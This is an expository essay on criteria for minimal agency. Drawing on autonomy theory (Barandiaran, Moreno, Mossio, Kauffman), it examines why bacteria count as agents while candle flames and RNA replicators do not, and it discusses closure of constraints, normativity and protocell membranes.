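# Criteria for minimal agency: constitutive organisation, offline regulation, and the line between agents and self-replicators

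## The question and its basic concepts

An agent, in the broadest sense, is something that acts in its surroundings, unlike a stone, which is only acted on. People are agents, and most of us would say the same of dogs and probably of ants. Researchers who study minimal agency ask which simpler things qualify and what the simplest possible agent would have to be like. The question belongs to theoretical biology and philosophy, but roboticists and chemists who study the origin of life also work on it. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out in *A Matter of Time* that writers use "agency" to mean self-maintenance, adaptive control, the pursuit of goals or anticipation, and that there is no consensus on where a merely self-organising system becomes an agent.

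The theory of biological autonomy, the work of Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio, Xabier Barandiaran and others, offers one of the most developed answers. It ties acting to the way living things produce and maintain themselves. Philosophers have more often started with humans who act for reasons. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that this starting point makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency, and the cases considered here are very simple.

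A test tube contains a strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, along with an enzyme that copies RNA and a supply of RNA's building blocks. The enzyme builds a complementary strand along the first, then uses the complement to make the original sequence again, and before long the tube is full of copies.

The heat of a candle flame melts the wax and turns it to vapour. The vapour burns and gives off more heat, and the hot gas rises and draws in fresh air from below. A draught bends the flame, which straightens again when the air is still.

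The last example is a bacterium in water that has more sugar on one side than on the other. The biophysicist Howard Berg built a microscope that could follow a single swimming cell, and Quanta Magazine's *What Physical Life Force Turns Biology's Wheels* (2026) describes what he saw. The cell swims straight by default. It keeps going while the nutrient concentration rises, and when the concentration drops, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. Over many such corrections, it drifts towards the food.

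Nearly everyone would say that a bacterium does things and that a replicating RNA molecule and a flame do not. The biologist Stuart Kauffman started from this reaction in *Molecular autonomous agents* (2003). He noted that we would all say the bacterium is going to get food, yet it is just a physical system. He asked what a physical system must be like before we can properly speak of "doings" as well as happenings. The reaction alone doesn't answer this, because the RNA also leaves descendants and the flame also keeps itself going. We need a few terms to say what they lack.

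### Staying in existence

A cup of tea cools until it reaches the temperature of the room, and is then at equilibrium. A system far from equilibrium would run down in the same way if energy or matter stopped flowing through it. Whirlpools, hurricanes, flames and cells are all examples, and last only as long as the flow does. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, contrasts such systems with rocks, crystals and planetary systems, which are held together by forces between their parts and need no supply of energy or matter. He thinks these durable structures are poor candidates for agency because they cannot generate new internal states by themselves or do work.

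Some of these flows create order through self-organisation, in which local interactions among many elements produce a pattern across the whole, and the pattern in turn helps to maintain those interactions. Barandiaran's example is a shallow layer of liquid on a hot surface. At first, heat passes upwards by conduction and the liquid stays uniform. With stronger heating, small fluctuations grow until the liquid breaks up into rolling Bénard cells, which carry heat away faster than conduction did. The heater supplies the energy, but the pattern comes from interactions within the liquid.

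Self-maintenance is a closely related idea that emphasises how a system persists once it exists. A system maintains itself when its own activity contributes to the conditions it needs to last. The flame does this by keeping the wax vapour hot enough to burn and pulling in the air that the burning uses up. If the burning stops even for a moment, both conditions vanish. A bacterium maintains itself far more thoroughly. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) describes a cell as persisting in form rather than in matter, because its molecules come and go all the time.

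The flame maintains itself but does not seem to act, partly because it can do only one thing. When a draught cools it or the wax runs low, the burning changes, but no part of the flame detects the change and responds to it. The wax, air and temperature together determine how it burns. Having effects is not enough for agency either. Barandiaran declines to call a tornado a full agent, although it has an identity of sorts and a destructive power that the air did not have before. He notes that such systems tend to be short-lived and have little capacity to adapt.

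Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, also contrast flames with organisms. A flame appears wherever the conditions are right, and one can understand it without knowing what came before it, while an organism always comes from an earlier organism. This may well be a mark of living things, as they propose, but it seems too strong as a test of agency because it would rule out a cell that a chemist had assembled from scratch, however the cell behaved. Their other point, that a self-maintaining system is not yet an agent unless it also acts on its environment to its own benefit, applies more directly to the flame.

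### Copying

The RNA strand raises a different problem, and it helps to distinguish replication from reproduction. Replication is the making of another structure with the same pattern, whatever does the copying, so a photocopier replicates a page. A cell reproduces when it divides, because it makes another system of its own kind through the same activity by which it builds and repairs its own parts.

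The RNA strand in the test tube supplies the pattern, and the enzyme does the assembling. Kauffman describes a six-unit strand of DNA that binds two three-unit pieces side by side and so links them into a second strand like itself. Günter von Kiedrowski achieved this reaction in the laboratory in 1986. This DNA strand is both template and catalyst, so it is a self-replicator in a fuller sense than the RNA. However, it does not make the three-unit pieces, and nothing in the reaction repairs or replaces the existing strand. By contrast, the cell Kauffman describes builds membranes and enzymes, task after task, until it has made a rough copy of itself.

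Not everyone distinguishes self-reproduction from self-replication. Kauffman uses both terms when he defines an autonomous agent, which for him must copy itself and carry out at least one thermodynamic work cycle (a repeating loop that couples a process that runs by itself to one that does not). Moreno and his colleague Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo took up Kauffman's concern with energy but emphasised self-maintenance. According to *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), they proposed that a minimal autonomous agent is a chemical system that actively constrains its own boundary conditions to maintain itself, whether or not it copies itself.

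The RNA's reliance on an enzyme it did not make does not in itself rule out agency, since every system far from equilibrium depends on its surroundings. A lecture on the teaching site Complexity Explorer compares such reliance to people's reliance on vitamins they do not make, and uses the comparison to argue for a spectrum of adaptive agency. On this view, a replicator can stop encoding whatever its environment reliably provides, but must encode the rest itself. But a person uses vitamins to rebuild the body that took them in, while the RNA strand has no comparable activity to which the enzyme could contribute.

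### Constraints and functions

The autonomy theorists use the term "constraint" to make that difference precise. A structure is a constraint on a process if it affects how the process runs and the process leaves it unaltered for as long as the process takes. Lactase, the enzyme that splits milk sugar, is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction that would otherwise hardly happen, and the reaction leaves it unchanged. The definition limits the time because enzymes do wear out over much longer periods, and something has to make new ones.

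Kauffman reaches the same conclusion from physics. Unconfined hot gas expands in every direction, but in a cylinder with a piston, its expansion pushes the piston one way, which is work. The cylinder and piston are constraints, and building them took work, so getting work generally requires constraints that themselves took work to build. A steam engine's constraints are built in a factory, whereas a cell builds its own. Kauffman pictures two small molecules in a cell that could react in three ways. The cell uses energy to join amino acids into an enzyme, which speeds up one of the three reactions. A product of that reaction drifts to the membrane and opens a channel that lets in ions, which may lead to the building of further constraints. Montévil and Mossio (2015) call it "closure" when constraints depend on one another for their upkeep in this way. The candle's wick is also a constraint,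 since it holds the melted wax where it can burn, but the flame did not make the wick and is slowly destroying it.

The older term "autopoiesis", or self-production, partly overlaps with this idea. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined it for a network of processes that continually produces the components that sustain the network and separate it from its surroundings. A living cell is the standard example, because its metabolism makes the membrane that holds it together.

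The concept of self-maintenance also lets us say what a part is *for*. In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) argue that a function is a contribution that a trait makes to maintaining the organisation that in turn maintains the trait. On this account, the heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping helps to keep the body alive and the living body keeps the heart in repair. The heart's thumping noise is not a function because it doesn't help to maintain the body. This account doesn't appeal to a designer, but a part can still fail to perform its function, as when a heart stops pumping and so no longer does what the body that sustains it requires.

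*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) reserves functions for self-maintaining systems that are both closed and differentiated, meaning that distinct parts contribute in distinct ways. The flame falls short here too, however long it burns, because it is hard to pick out a part with its own job when the burning does everything.

### Why the usual definitions do not settle it

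Barandiaran and his colleagues collected several short definitions of an agent from artificial intelligence and robotics. In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Pattie Maes defines it as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment. Randall Beer also requires an agent to pursue goals, which may be internal or external.

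These definitions work for an engineer, who already knows which object is the robot and what it is supposed to do. They don't settle whether the flame or the RNA is an agent, since one can view even the flame as sensing the draught that bends it. Barandiaran and colleagues object that "sensing", "action" and "goal" need explaining just as much as "agent" does, so a definition built from them leaves agency unexplained.

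Two things go unexplained. The first is what counts as the system. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" for the person who sits there, but nothing about the objects themselves separates them from the rest of the office. The same problem arises with the test tube. If the system is only the RNA strand, the enzyme is part of its environment and does the copying from outside, whereas if the system is everything in the tube, the system itself does the copying. We can't use sensors and effectors to choose between these options, because we have to draw the system's boundary before we can identify its sensors and effectors.

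The other question is whose goals the system is pursuing. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees, but the householder chose that temperature. López-Díaz and Gershenson observe that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, though the norms behind it have different origins. They argue that if any state an observer can describe as preferred counts as a goal, we can no longer tell a system's own norms from those that somebody else has imposed on it. The bacterium differs from the thermostat because sugar matters to its continued existence whether or not anyone is watching.

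Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings, be a source of its own activity, and act by norms of its own. They too begin from common usage and check their results against it, so they cannot claim to have proved that a flame is not an agent. Kauffman acknowledges the same limit in his own definition, saying that definitions are neither true nor false, only useful or useless. We can fairly demand that a definition of agency classify systems for a reason that helps explain how they work.

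### The simplest agent known and the simplest possible

Moreno (2018), in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, distinguishes two possible meanings of "minimal agent". The term may mean the simplest agent we know of, or the simplest agent that could exist, whether it arose during the origin of life or was made in a laboratory.

The two may differ greatly. If Soto and Sonnenschein are right that only cells can express minimal agency, then the simplest known agent is some single-celled organism. But any such organism is the product of billions of years of evolution, and much of its machinery may have nothing to do with what makes it an agent. Moreno calls the second sense the more radical one because it directs attention to the simplest organisation and materials that would produce a capacity to act, rather than to how living things happen to do it. He argues that we still need to study how agents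 arose in biology, both to make sense of paradoxical cases and to learn how to make artificial agents, though he grants that synthetic methods, which build candidates and test whether they act, may seem better suited to the task.

The second sense requires conditions that do not mention bacteria or any other particular organism. Autonomy theorists derive them by asking what self-maintenance has to include and what has to be added to it. Barandiaran and Moreno, in *Adaptivity*, hold that a basic metabolism may already be enough to ground norms and functions, but that adapting to circumstances also takes a regulatory subsystem. Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, use "regulation" more narrowly than most biologists, to mean control by dedicated subsystems outside the core network that produces and maintains the cell's components. An agent must therefore produce and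 maintain itself through parts that contribute to this in different ways. It must also produce a dedicated subsystem that adjusts what the whole system does, and whose activity does not simply follow the rate at which the system produces it.

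## Three conditions an agent must meet

A system can maintain itself without acting, so a definition of agency must require more than self-maintenance. Barandiaran and colleagues describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a specific environment, which they expect to be uncontroversial. They derive three conditions from this description: individuality (the system marks itself off from its surroundings), interactional asymmetry, and normativity (it acts by norms of its own). Interactional asymmetry means that the system must modulate its coupling with the environment (how each affects the other), not merely undergo it.

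They apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

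The last column applies only to the interaction named in the first column. For example, a kitten is an agent when it stalks a ball of wool, but not when its mother warms it.

### Individuality

A cell makes the membrane that encloses it, so its boundary doesn't depend on where anyone decides to draw it. A gas in a container, by contrast, has a definite volume only because the walls hold it in. Without them, it spreads until no boundary separates it from the surrounding air.

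Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must set its own boundary because the alternative leads to a regress. If an observer has to pick the system out, then the observer is an agent too and needs another observer to pick it out, and so on. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an organism has an identity of its own, whereas a machine gets its identity from people.

The regress argument shows only that some agents must set their own boundaries, because if every agent's boundary were set by another agent, the first could never be set. It leaves open whether other agents, perhaps robots, could have boundaries set by us. Excluding them requires a further argument, which belongs to the third condition, that a thing whose boundary is set by others also has its goals set by others.

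Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition of asymmetry and normativity, because a system has to exist before it can modulate anything or have standards of its own. So no case can show that those two are insufficient without individuality, including the gas, which fails all three conditions.

### Interactional asymmetry

An individual can benefit, by its own standards, from something it doesn't do. In passive osmosis, water crosses a cell's membrane because the concentrations on the two sides differ. The result may be what the cell needs, but the cell doesn't bring it about. Similarly, a kitten needs warmth to survive, but its mother provides it, and a patient benefits from an operation that the surgeon performs.

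It is harder to say what "doing" adds. On one proposal, which Barandiaran and colleagues associate with Kauffman and with Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, an agent gathers and channels the energy for its actions. Barandiaran illustrates the appeal of this idea elsewhere with a whispered word, which carries about a billionth of a joule but can set millions of people moving because they supply the remaining energy themselves. Pushing the same bodies from outside would take at least a billion joules.

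We would say that a gliding bird is flying somewhere, even though the wind supplies nearly all the energy and the bird moves its wings only slightly. If action required the agent to supply most of the energy, gliding would not clearly count as action. One could reply that the wing movements cause the flight, but then "cause" no longer means supplying the energy.

The other proposal is to record the system and its environment over time and test statistically whether changes in the system reliably precede and predict changes in the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues object that the usual measures assume fairly steady data and only weak non-linearity, conditions that many interactions don't meet. They also compare a person who dives off a cliff into the sea with one who falls off it. The dive is an action and the fall is an accident, but apart from a split second at the edge, the two descents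 are physically almost the same because gravity and air resistance dominate both. A researcher would need a large sample of nearly identical descents to tell them apart statistically.

Their own proposal is weaker than a claim about causes. An agent modulates the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other, and it need do so only some of the time. They write this as three equations:

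$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E) \qquad (1)$$

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E) \qquad (2)$$

$$\Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q \qquad (3)$$

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of the environment. In the first equation, *dS/dt* is the rate at which the agent's state changes, and the rule *F* gives this rate from the present states of both agent and environment. The second equation does the same for the environment, with its own rule, *G*. So far the equations are symmetric between agent and environment, as they would be for any two things that affect each other.

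The subscript *Q* denotes all the conditions and constraints under which those two rules hold, including constraints inside the agent. At a given time, the agent can change some of these conditions, labelled *p*. In the third equation, the change in them, *Δp*, depends on the agent's state, *S*, through a rule *H* that applies during the interval *T*. *E* does not appear on the right-hand side, and the environment has no matching equation. The environment can still influence what the agent does, but only through *S*, as when sugar alters the internal state of a bacterium.

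A diver standing on the cliff is coupled to solid ground, which is part of *Q*. Her muscles contract (a change in *S*) and she leaves the ground (a change in *p*). The first two equations then apply under new conditions, and she falls like any other body. Someone who slips ends up under the same conditions, but not through their own modulation. The same contractions a hundred metres inland would produce only a small hop, so what counts as a given action also depends on the rest of *Q*.

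The equations also clarify the osmosis case. The cell contributes to osmosis because it made the membrane, which affects how fast water crosses. But a membrane with fixed permeability is an unchanging part of *Q*. A cell changes *p* when it alters its membrane's permeability or pumps ions out against their concentration gradient. Barandiaran and colleagues cite ion pumping as one of the simplest examples of the asymmetry they describe.

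### Normativity

A Parkinson's tremor meets the first two conditions. The person is an individual, and the person's own body produces and powers the movements, which change how it interacts with its surroundings. Still, we don't call the tremor something the person does. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, this is because the movements aren't governed by any norm of the person's own. They distinguish modulating this interaction, or coupling, from regulating it, and define regulating as modulating in order to satisfy a norm.

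They use "norm" to mean any condition that a process must reach or respect, and at this level they use it interchangeably with "goal". The norm has to come from the system itself, so a tremor wouldn't become an action just because a physiotherapist graded it.

### The full definition

The three conditions say what an agent must be like but don't describe anything that could meet them. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore add what they call a generative definition, which describes a kind of organisation and is supposed to imply the three conditions. In short, it defines an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with the environment according to norms set by what it needs to survive.

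The longer version of the definition has two parts. First, the system must be a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and any process would run down if cut off from the rest. The network must also need certain conditions that depend on its environment, which consists of the outside processes that affect the network and are affected by it. Second, the system must change the constraints on its coupling with the environment in a way that helps maintain some of the processes that make up the system. The first part is meant to secure individuality and norms, and the second is meant to secure asymmetry. The definition applies to one coupling at a time, so the kitten can be an agent in one respect and not in another.

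A candle flame is a good test of this definition. The burning, the supply of wax vapour and the inflow of air sustain one another, and none lasts long without the others. The flame seems to satisfy the first part of the definition, or nearly satisfy it, so the second part has to exclude it.

Whether a flame meets the asymmetry condition depends on how one writes the equations. If the inflow of air is one more variable, flame and air affect each other and there is no asymmetry. If the inflow is a condition in *Q*, the flame meets the condition, because it alters the inflow to its own benefit by burning hotter. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a variable and what as a parameter. They note that some constraints, like the diver's relation to the cliff edge, can't be rewritten as ordinary variables. But they don't require this of every *p*, and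 the permeability of a membrane could probably be rewritten too. They would like a definition that anyone could apply almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables, and they say that theirs is not yet complete.

The definition doesn't mention life. The processes in the network may be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that living organisation is sufficient but not necessary for agency, at least where survival requires regulating interactions. They think robots might one day qualify through self-sustaining habits.

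This breadth helps account for the many things people and animals do that contribute nothing to their survival. A habit can have its own conditions for persisting, and an action can serve those. The drawback is that a smoker's habit, which each cigarette strengthens, might then count as a self-maintaining network with its own norm, at odds with the body that carries it out.

Autonomy theorists have since given a shorter definition, on which a system is an agent if its constitutive organisation (the network of mutually dependent constraints that produces and maintains its parts) enables its behaviour towards the environment, and that behaviour helps to maintain the organisation. This definition is easier to remember and ties agency firmly to living things, but it leaves out the clause about modulation. Passive osmosis would therefore qualify unless "behaviour" implies that the system controls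 the exchange, because a cell's organisation produces the membrane through which osmosis takes place, and the osmosis may help to keep the cell going. Proponents of the shorter definition do speak of control, but the longer one has the advantage of specifying what control involves.

### From what a system needs to what it ought to do

If a cell stops making membrane, it falls apart. The definition also requires the claim that such a cell has failed to do what it ought to do, and this is the weakest step in the argument.

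Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, trace the difficulty to David Hume, who saw no valid way to infer what ought to be from what is. They follow Immanuel Kant in asking what makes a thing possible, instead of inferring how it ought to be from how it is. On this view, truthfulness is a norm of conversation because nobody could communicate if everybody lied all the time. Likewise, a cell's norms are whatever has to happen for the cell to exist.

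García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, thinks this gives only a conditional explanation, which says that one thing can't happen without another. He thinks purposes also require something that benefits. In his example, molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. The set produces itself, but the new As, Bs and Cs are just more molecules and "the set" is an abstraction, so he finds nothing that could benefit.

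The example has some force, because the three catalysts are constraints that depend on one another and so come close to closure. His argument about hearts is less convincing. He says that hearts are necessary for heart attacks, but that causing heart attacks is not their function. Mossio and colleagues can agree, because they count only contributions to maintaining the organism as functions, and a heart attack makes no such contribution.

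García-Valdecasas prefers Terrence Deacon's theory, in which two self-organising processes keep each other from using up what they run on. *Origins of biological teleology* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2024) offers a molecular model of such a system as proof that a simple kind of purpose is physically possible. But in this theory the system benefits by staying intact, so anyone who doubts that persistence is good for a chemical network can raise the same doubt here.

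The autonomy theorists' reply begins with how organisms persist. Jonas observed that an organism, unlike a rock, must act to continue existing. Di Paolo calls this condition precariousness. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that there is something an organism ought to do to continue existing, whether or not it does it. By contrast, Barandiaran (2025) remarks in *Organizational accounts of malfunction* that neither a planet whose orbit becomes unstable nor a melting snow crystal does anything wrong.

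In that paper he also locates norms in the relations among a system's parts. His example is a chemical cycle in which A turns into B and a waste product, B turns into C and a molecule of membrane, and C combines with food to make two molecules of A. If A stopped turning into B, production of both C and membrane would eventually stop. The other parts thus "presuppose" that A works in a certain way, and that way of working is the norm for A. This account needs no beneficiary beyond the network. By the same reasoning, though, García-Valdecasas's bare cycle seems to have norms too, unless one also requires a membrane or some other difference in what the parts do.

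### Measuring a norm

Barandiaran and Egbert set out to show that norms of this kind can be calculated. Their model reduces a metabolism to one equation:

$$\frac{d[A]}{dt} = -\frac{k_b[A]^3}{6} + \frac{k_f[F][A]^2}{2} - k_d[A]$$

Here [*A*] is the total concentration of the network's own molecules, and [*F*] is the concentration of food. The middle term is the rate at which the network turns food into more of itself. The first term is the rate of the reverse reaction, and the last is the rate of decay. The rate constants *k* are 0.45 for the reverse reaction and 1 for each of the other two processes.

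With food fixed at 1.4, a network that starts with [*A*] above about 1.76 settles at 7.57, and one that starts below 1.76 dies out. If food stays below about 1.09, the network dies out whatever its starting [*A*]. In some states, then, the network is still alive but will die unless conditions change. Barandiaran and Egbert call these states the precarious region. For each point in this region, they calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the network back to safety in time, and they call these values the normative field. In the terminal region, which lies below the precarious one, food can no longer enter fast enough to save the network.

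They then put the metabolism into a simulated cell that swims towards food with some random error. Behaviour follows the norm when its effect correlates positively with the normative field. One simulated cell strayed from the right course twice and survived, while another did not gain food fast enough and died. The normative field allows for degrees of failure, whereas older models treated the limit of survival as a line that a system either crosses or doesn't, so they could not represent a mistake that the system survives. Barandiaran later used the field to distinguish parts that work in the right direction but too slowly from parts that work in the wrong direction or have no effect.

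The calculation answers one worry about norms, that they exist only in the observer's judgement, because the chemistry determines how much more food the network needs. But the same equation has another stable state, at zero, and one could equally calculate the smallest drop in food that would take the network there. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer living to dying. The autonomy theorists' best available answer is that at zero no system remains for a standard to belong to. This explains why the standard belongs to the living network, but not why the network should go on living.

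That may be enough for the definition, which requires a standard of success that comes from the system but doesn't require the cell to have a duty or a reason to survive. However, the more modest reading sets a low bar for having a norm. A flame short of air also needs a certain amount more to keep burning. If that gives the flame a norm, then normativity doesn't distinguish flames from bacteria, and the asymmetry condition has to do so.

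The main rival account derives norms from natural selection. According to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a trait malfunctions when it can't do what selection favoured it for. This account doesn't rely on the value of persisting, but it is poorly suited to identifying the simplest possible agent. Barandiaran objects that a new trait would have no function, however much it helped the organism. On this account, the first agents, or one that a chemist assembled tomorrow, would have no history of selection and so no norms to act on.

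Barandiaran and Egbert deny that a system's norms themselves have any causal effect, since a norm is a fact about what would happen under various conditions. Their simulated cell responds only to the food outside, not to the state of its own metabolism. It does the right thing because more food is always better in this model, and they say it follows its norm "blindly". They suggest making its swimming depend on [*A*] as well, so that the process that sets the norm also influences the behaviour.

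Barandiaran and colleagues had already argued for a stronger condition in a footnote, where they say that adaptive modulation must come from the system as a whole and not from a subsystem in charge of regulation. They reason that a subsystem that applied a fixed norm regardless of the agent's state would act on the agent like an outside constraint. This appears to contradict the view that an agent needs a dedicated regulatory subsystem. It also makes reflexes hard to classify, because they are adaptive but run largely by themselves, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave their status open. Their argument applies only to a regulator that ignores the condition of the rest of the system, so it need not rule out a dedicated subsystem that the system itself produces and whose activity depends on how the system is faring.

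## A constitutive organisation with several kinds of function

A system can produce its own regulator only if it already has a constitutive organisation that keeps it in existence. Autonomy theorists hold that the parts of this organisation must contribute in different ways. A set of catalysts that speed up one another's production, like García-Valdecasas's A, B and C, makes more of itself, but all its parts do the same kind of thing. The way a cell powers its own construction helps explain why that may not be enough.

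### Energy, work and constraints

Kauffman used the piston to argue that energy does work only when a constraint channels it, and that constraints take work to build. In a cell, constraints channel energy into work that builds constraints, which he calls a work-constraint cycle. In *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) trace part of the idea to Peter Atkins, who defined work as a coordinated and constrained release of energy.

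Sugar that burns in air releases its energy as heat. Inside a cell, enzymes break sugar down in small steps and use some of the energy to make ATP, the molecule that carries energy from one reaction to another. Amino acids don't readily join into chains by themselves, because joining them takes energy. The cell's protein-building machinery couples the joining to reactions, powered by ATP, that release more energy than the joining takes up. The chains fold into enzymes, some of which replace the worn-out enzymes that were breaking down the sugar. Every step gives off some heat, so the cycle stops unless more food comes in.

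The constraints themselves supply none of this energy. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, argue that no matter or energy passes from a constraint to the process it channels. They argue that this holds even for the heart, which pushes the blood, because the energy comes from fuel that each beat uses up in the heart's muscle cells. The constraint is the heart's architecture, including its shape and electrical conduction system. This architecture turns the energy into a directed push and is almost unchanged after the beat.

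Whether something is a constraint also depends on which process we consider. ATP is not a constraint on a reaction that breaks it down for energy. But over a full cycle, the cell breaks ATP down and then recharges it. The molecule ends as it began, so Montévil and Mossio count it as a constraint on the transfer of energy.

Most of the reactions that enzymes speed up could happen without them, though some would take centuries. A description that listed only a cell's reactions would therefore include nothing impossible, but it would seem a coincidence that they happen together, at the right speeds and in the same place. Constraints such as enzymes explain why they do.

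### Closure of constraints

In the work-constraint cycle, a cell's constraints depend on one another, and Montévil and Mossio define this dependence precisely. One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that produces some feature the first needs to act as a constraint. For example, an enzyme depends on both a ribosome and a strand of messenger RNA, because the ribosome builds the enzyme by following the strand's sequence, without using up itself or the strand. Dependence is direct if no further process is needed before the feature is in place.

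A set of constraints is closed if it meets three conditions:

1. Each constraint depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set.
2. Each constraint has at least one other in the set that depends on it, directly or indirectly.
3. The set does not split into two sets that are each closed.

The diagram below shows three constraints and is far simpler than any real cell. Each arrow runs from one constraint to another that depends on it.

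```
energy-capturing protein  -- powers the building of -->      enzyme
enzyme                    -- makes lipids for -->            membrane
membrane                  -- keeps from drifting away -->    enzyme
membrane                  -- holds in working position -->   energy-capturing protein
```

The energy-capturing protein sits across the membrane and uses light or food to make ATP, which the cell needs to build the enzyme. The enzyme makes lipids, the fatty molecules that form the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzyme concentrated and holds the energy-capturing protein where it can work. The enzyme depends only indirectly on the energy-capturing protein, because the cell has to make ATP before it can join amino acids. But the enzyme depends directly on the membrane to stay concentrated, which is enough for the first condition. The membrane depends directly on the enzyme if we treat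 the lipids' spontaneous entry into the membrane as the last step of the process that the enzyme channels.

Closure doesn't make a system self-sufficient. If the cell lives in a flask, the glass helps maintain the cell by holding the broth, but the glass is outside the closed set because the cell does nothing to maintain it. Anything the cell makes that does nothing for the cell is also outside the set.

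Many constraints act much faster than the cell makes them, but a closed set must also include at least one that acts more slowly than it is made. If every constraint took longer to make than to act, tracing each one back to whatever makes it would lead to slower and slower processes, and the chain could never return to its starting point. Montévil and Mossio's example of a slow-acting constraint is alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that helps bone to harden. The hardening takes longer than building the enzyme, so the body has to keep up a steady supply.

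Closure also differs from other circular arrangements, such as the water cycle. Clouds become rain, rain feeds rivers, rivers run to the sea, and the sea gives rise to clouds. Each thing turns into the next, and the water is channelled mainly by the ground and the sun, which don't depend on the cycle. A river does cut its own bed, but a bed that depends only on the water running through it doesn't depend on another constraint, as closure requires.

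Feedback loops are easy to confuse with closure. Bich and colleagues describe a negative feedback loop as one in which the output of a process affects the constraint that controls the process. For example, the product of an enzyme may build up, bind to the enzyme and slow it down. A thermostat similarly switches a heater on and off according to the room's temperature, which the heater changes. In such a loop, one quantity goes down when another goes up, whereas closure requires the parts to depend on one another for their existence. The thermostat doesn't build or repair the heater, and both would continue to exist if someone cut the wire between them. A cell contains many feedback loops, but giving a machine more feedback doesn't bring it closer to closure.

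One difficulty is that closure may extend beyond the individual. Montévil and Mossio imagine a group in which some people hunt and others cook, so that each depends on the rest. They suggest that the group is not strictly closed, because hunting helps to maintain people only indirectly, through other processes that follow it. They concede that the case needs a finer description. Their answer is plausible for hunters and cooks, but it makes the boundary of the individual depend on a technical distinction that would be hard to apply to organisms living in close symbiosis.

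### Why one kind of function is not enough

None of the three conditions requires the constraints to be of different kinds. A ring of catalysts could in principle meet all three, so the argument for several kinds of function has to come from chemistry.

Bich and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of control in a cell. Kinetic control sets the rates of reactions, usually through catalysts. Spatial control governs where molecules can go, usually through a membrane that lets only some substances through. They argue that kinetic control alone could never hold a metabolism together, because the molecules would drift apart. Ruiz-Mirazo, Briones and de la Escosura (2017), in *Chemical roots of biological evolution*, point out that dilution is a problem for every theory of the origin of life that begins with molecules loose in water, whether those molecules copy themselves or form a metabolic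 network.

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the point. Suppose that each molecule of a catalyst brings about the production of one more molecule per hour, and that molecules diffuse away at a rate *l*. The number of molecules nearby, *N*, then changes according to

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = (1 - l)N$$

Suppose *l* is 2 per hour in open water. Loss then exceeds production, and 1,000 molecules fall to about seven in five hours. If a membrane cuts *l* to 0.5 per hour, the same catalyst, working at the same rate, increases from 1,000 molecules to about 12,000 in the same time.

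The membrane can't do this indefinitely unless something renews it. Suppose it decays at 0.1 per hour, and the loss of catalyst rises linearly as the membrane decays, from 0.5 with the membrane intact to 2 with none left. The catalyst increases for about four hours, until loss overtakes production, and after a day almost none remains. If the catalyst also makes lipids, it can repair the membrane, but this leaves less activity for making more catalyst. With these numbers, it can devote up to half its activity to the membrane before its own production falls below the loss of 0.5.

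Moreno (2016), in *Some conceptual issues in the transition from chemistry to biology*, applies the same comparison of rates to whole systems. A self-maintaining system will disintegrate if it replaces its components more slowly than they decay, and grow if it replaces them faster. A growing system with a membrane may become unstable at a certain size and divide. Moreno therefore treats reproduction as a result of self-maintenance under the right conditions.

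Besides slowing leaks, a real membrane has to let some substances through. If it blocks everything, food stays out and waste stays in. If it lets only water through, water may flow in until the compartment bursts. Moreno argues that a simple lipid bubble would soon limit the chemistry inside it, and that the membrane and the chemistry could develop only together. The chemistry might supply short chains of amino acids that lodge in the membrane and let particular substances through. The membrane would in turn allow concentration differences to build up between inside and outside, which could store energy. For a similar reason, *Framing major prebiotic transitions as stages of protocell development* (2017) treats integrated protocells, rather than replicating molecules inside passive compartments, as the proper units of evolution before life.

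Still, the dilution argument shows only that the chemistry must be confined, and a pore in a rock can confine it. Moreno himself thinks porous surfaces may have helped early reaction cycles to form, and Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues allow that droplets without a membrane might also provide confinement. Closure rules out the pore, because the pore doesn't depend on the chemistry it confines. The requirement that the system make its own boundary therefore rests on both arguments together.

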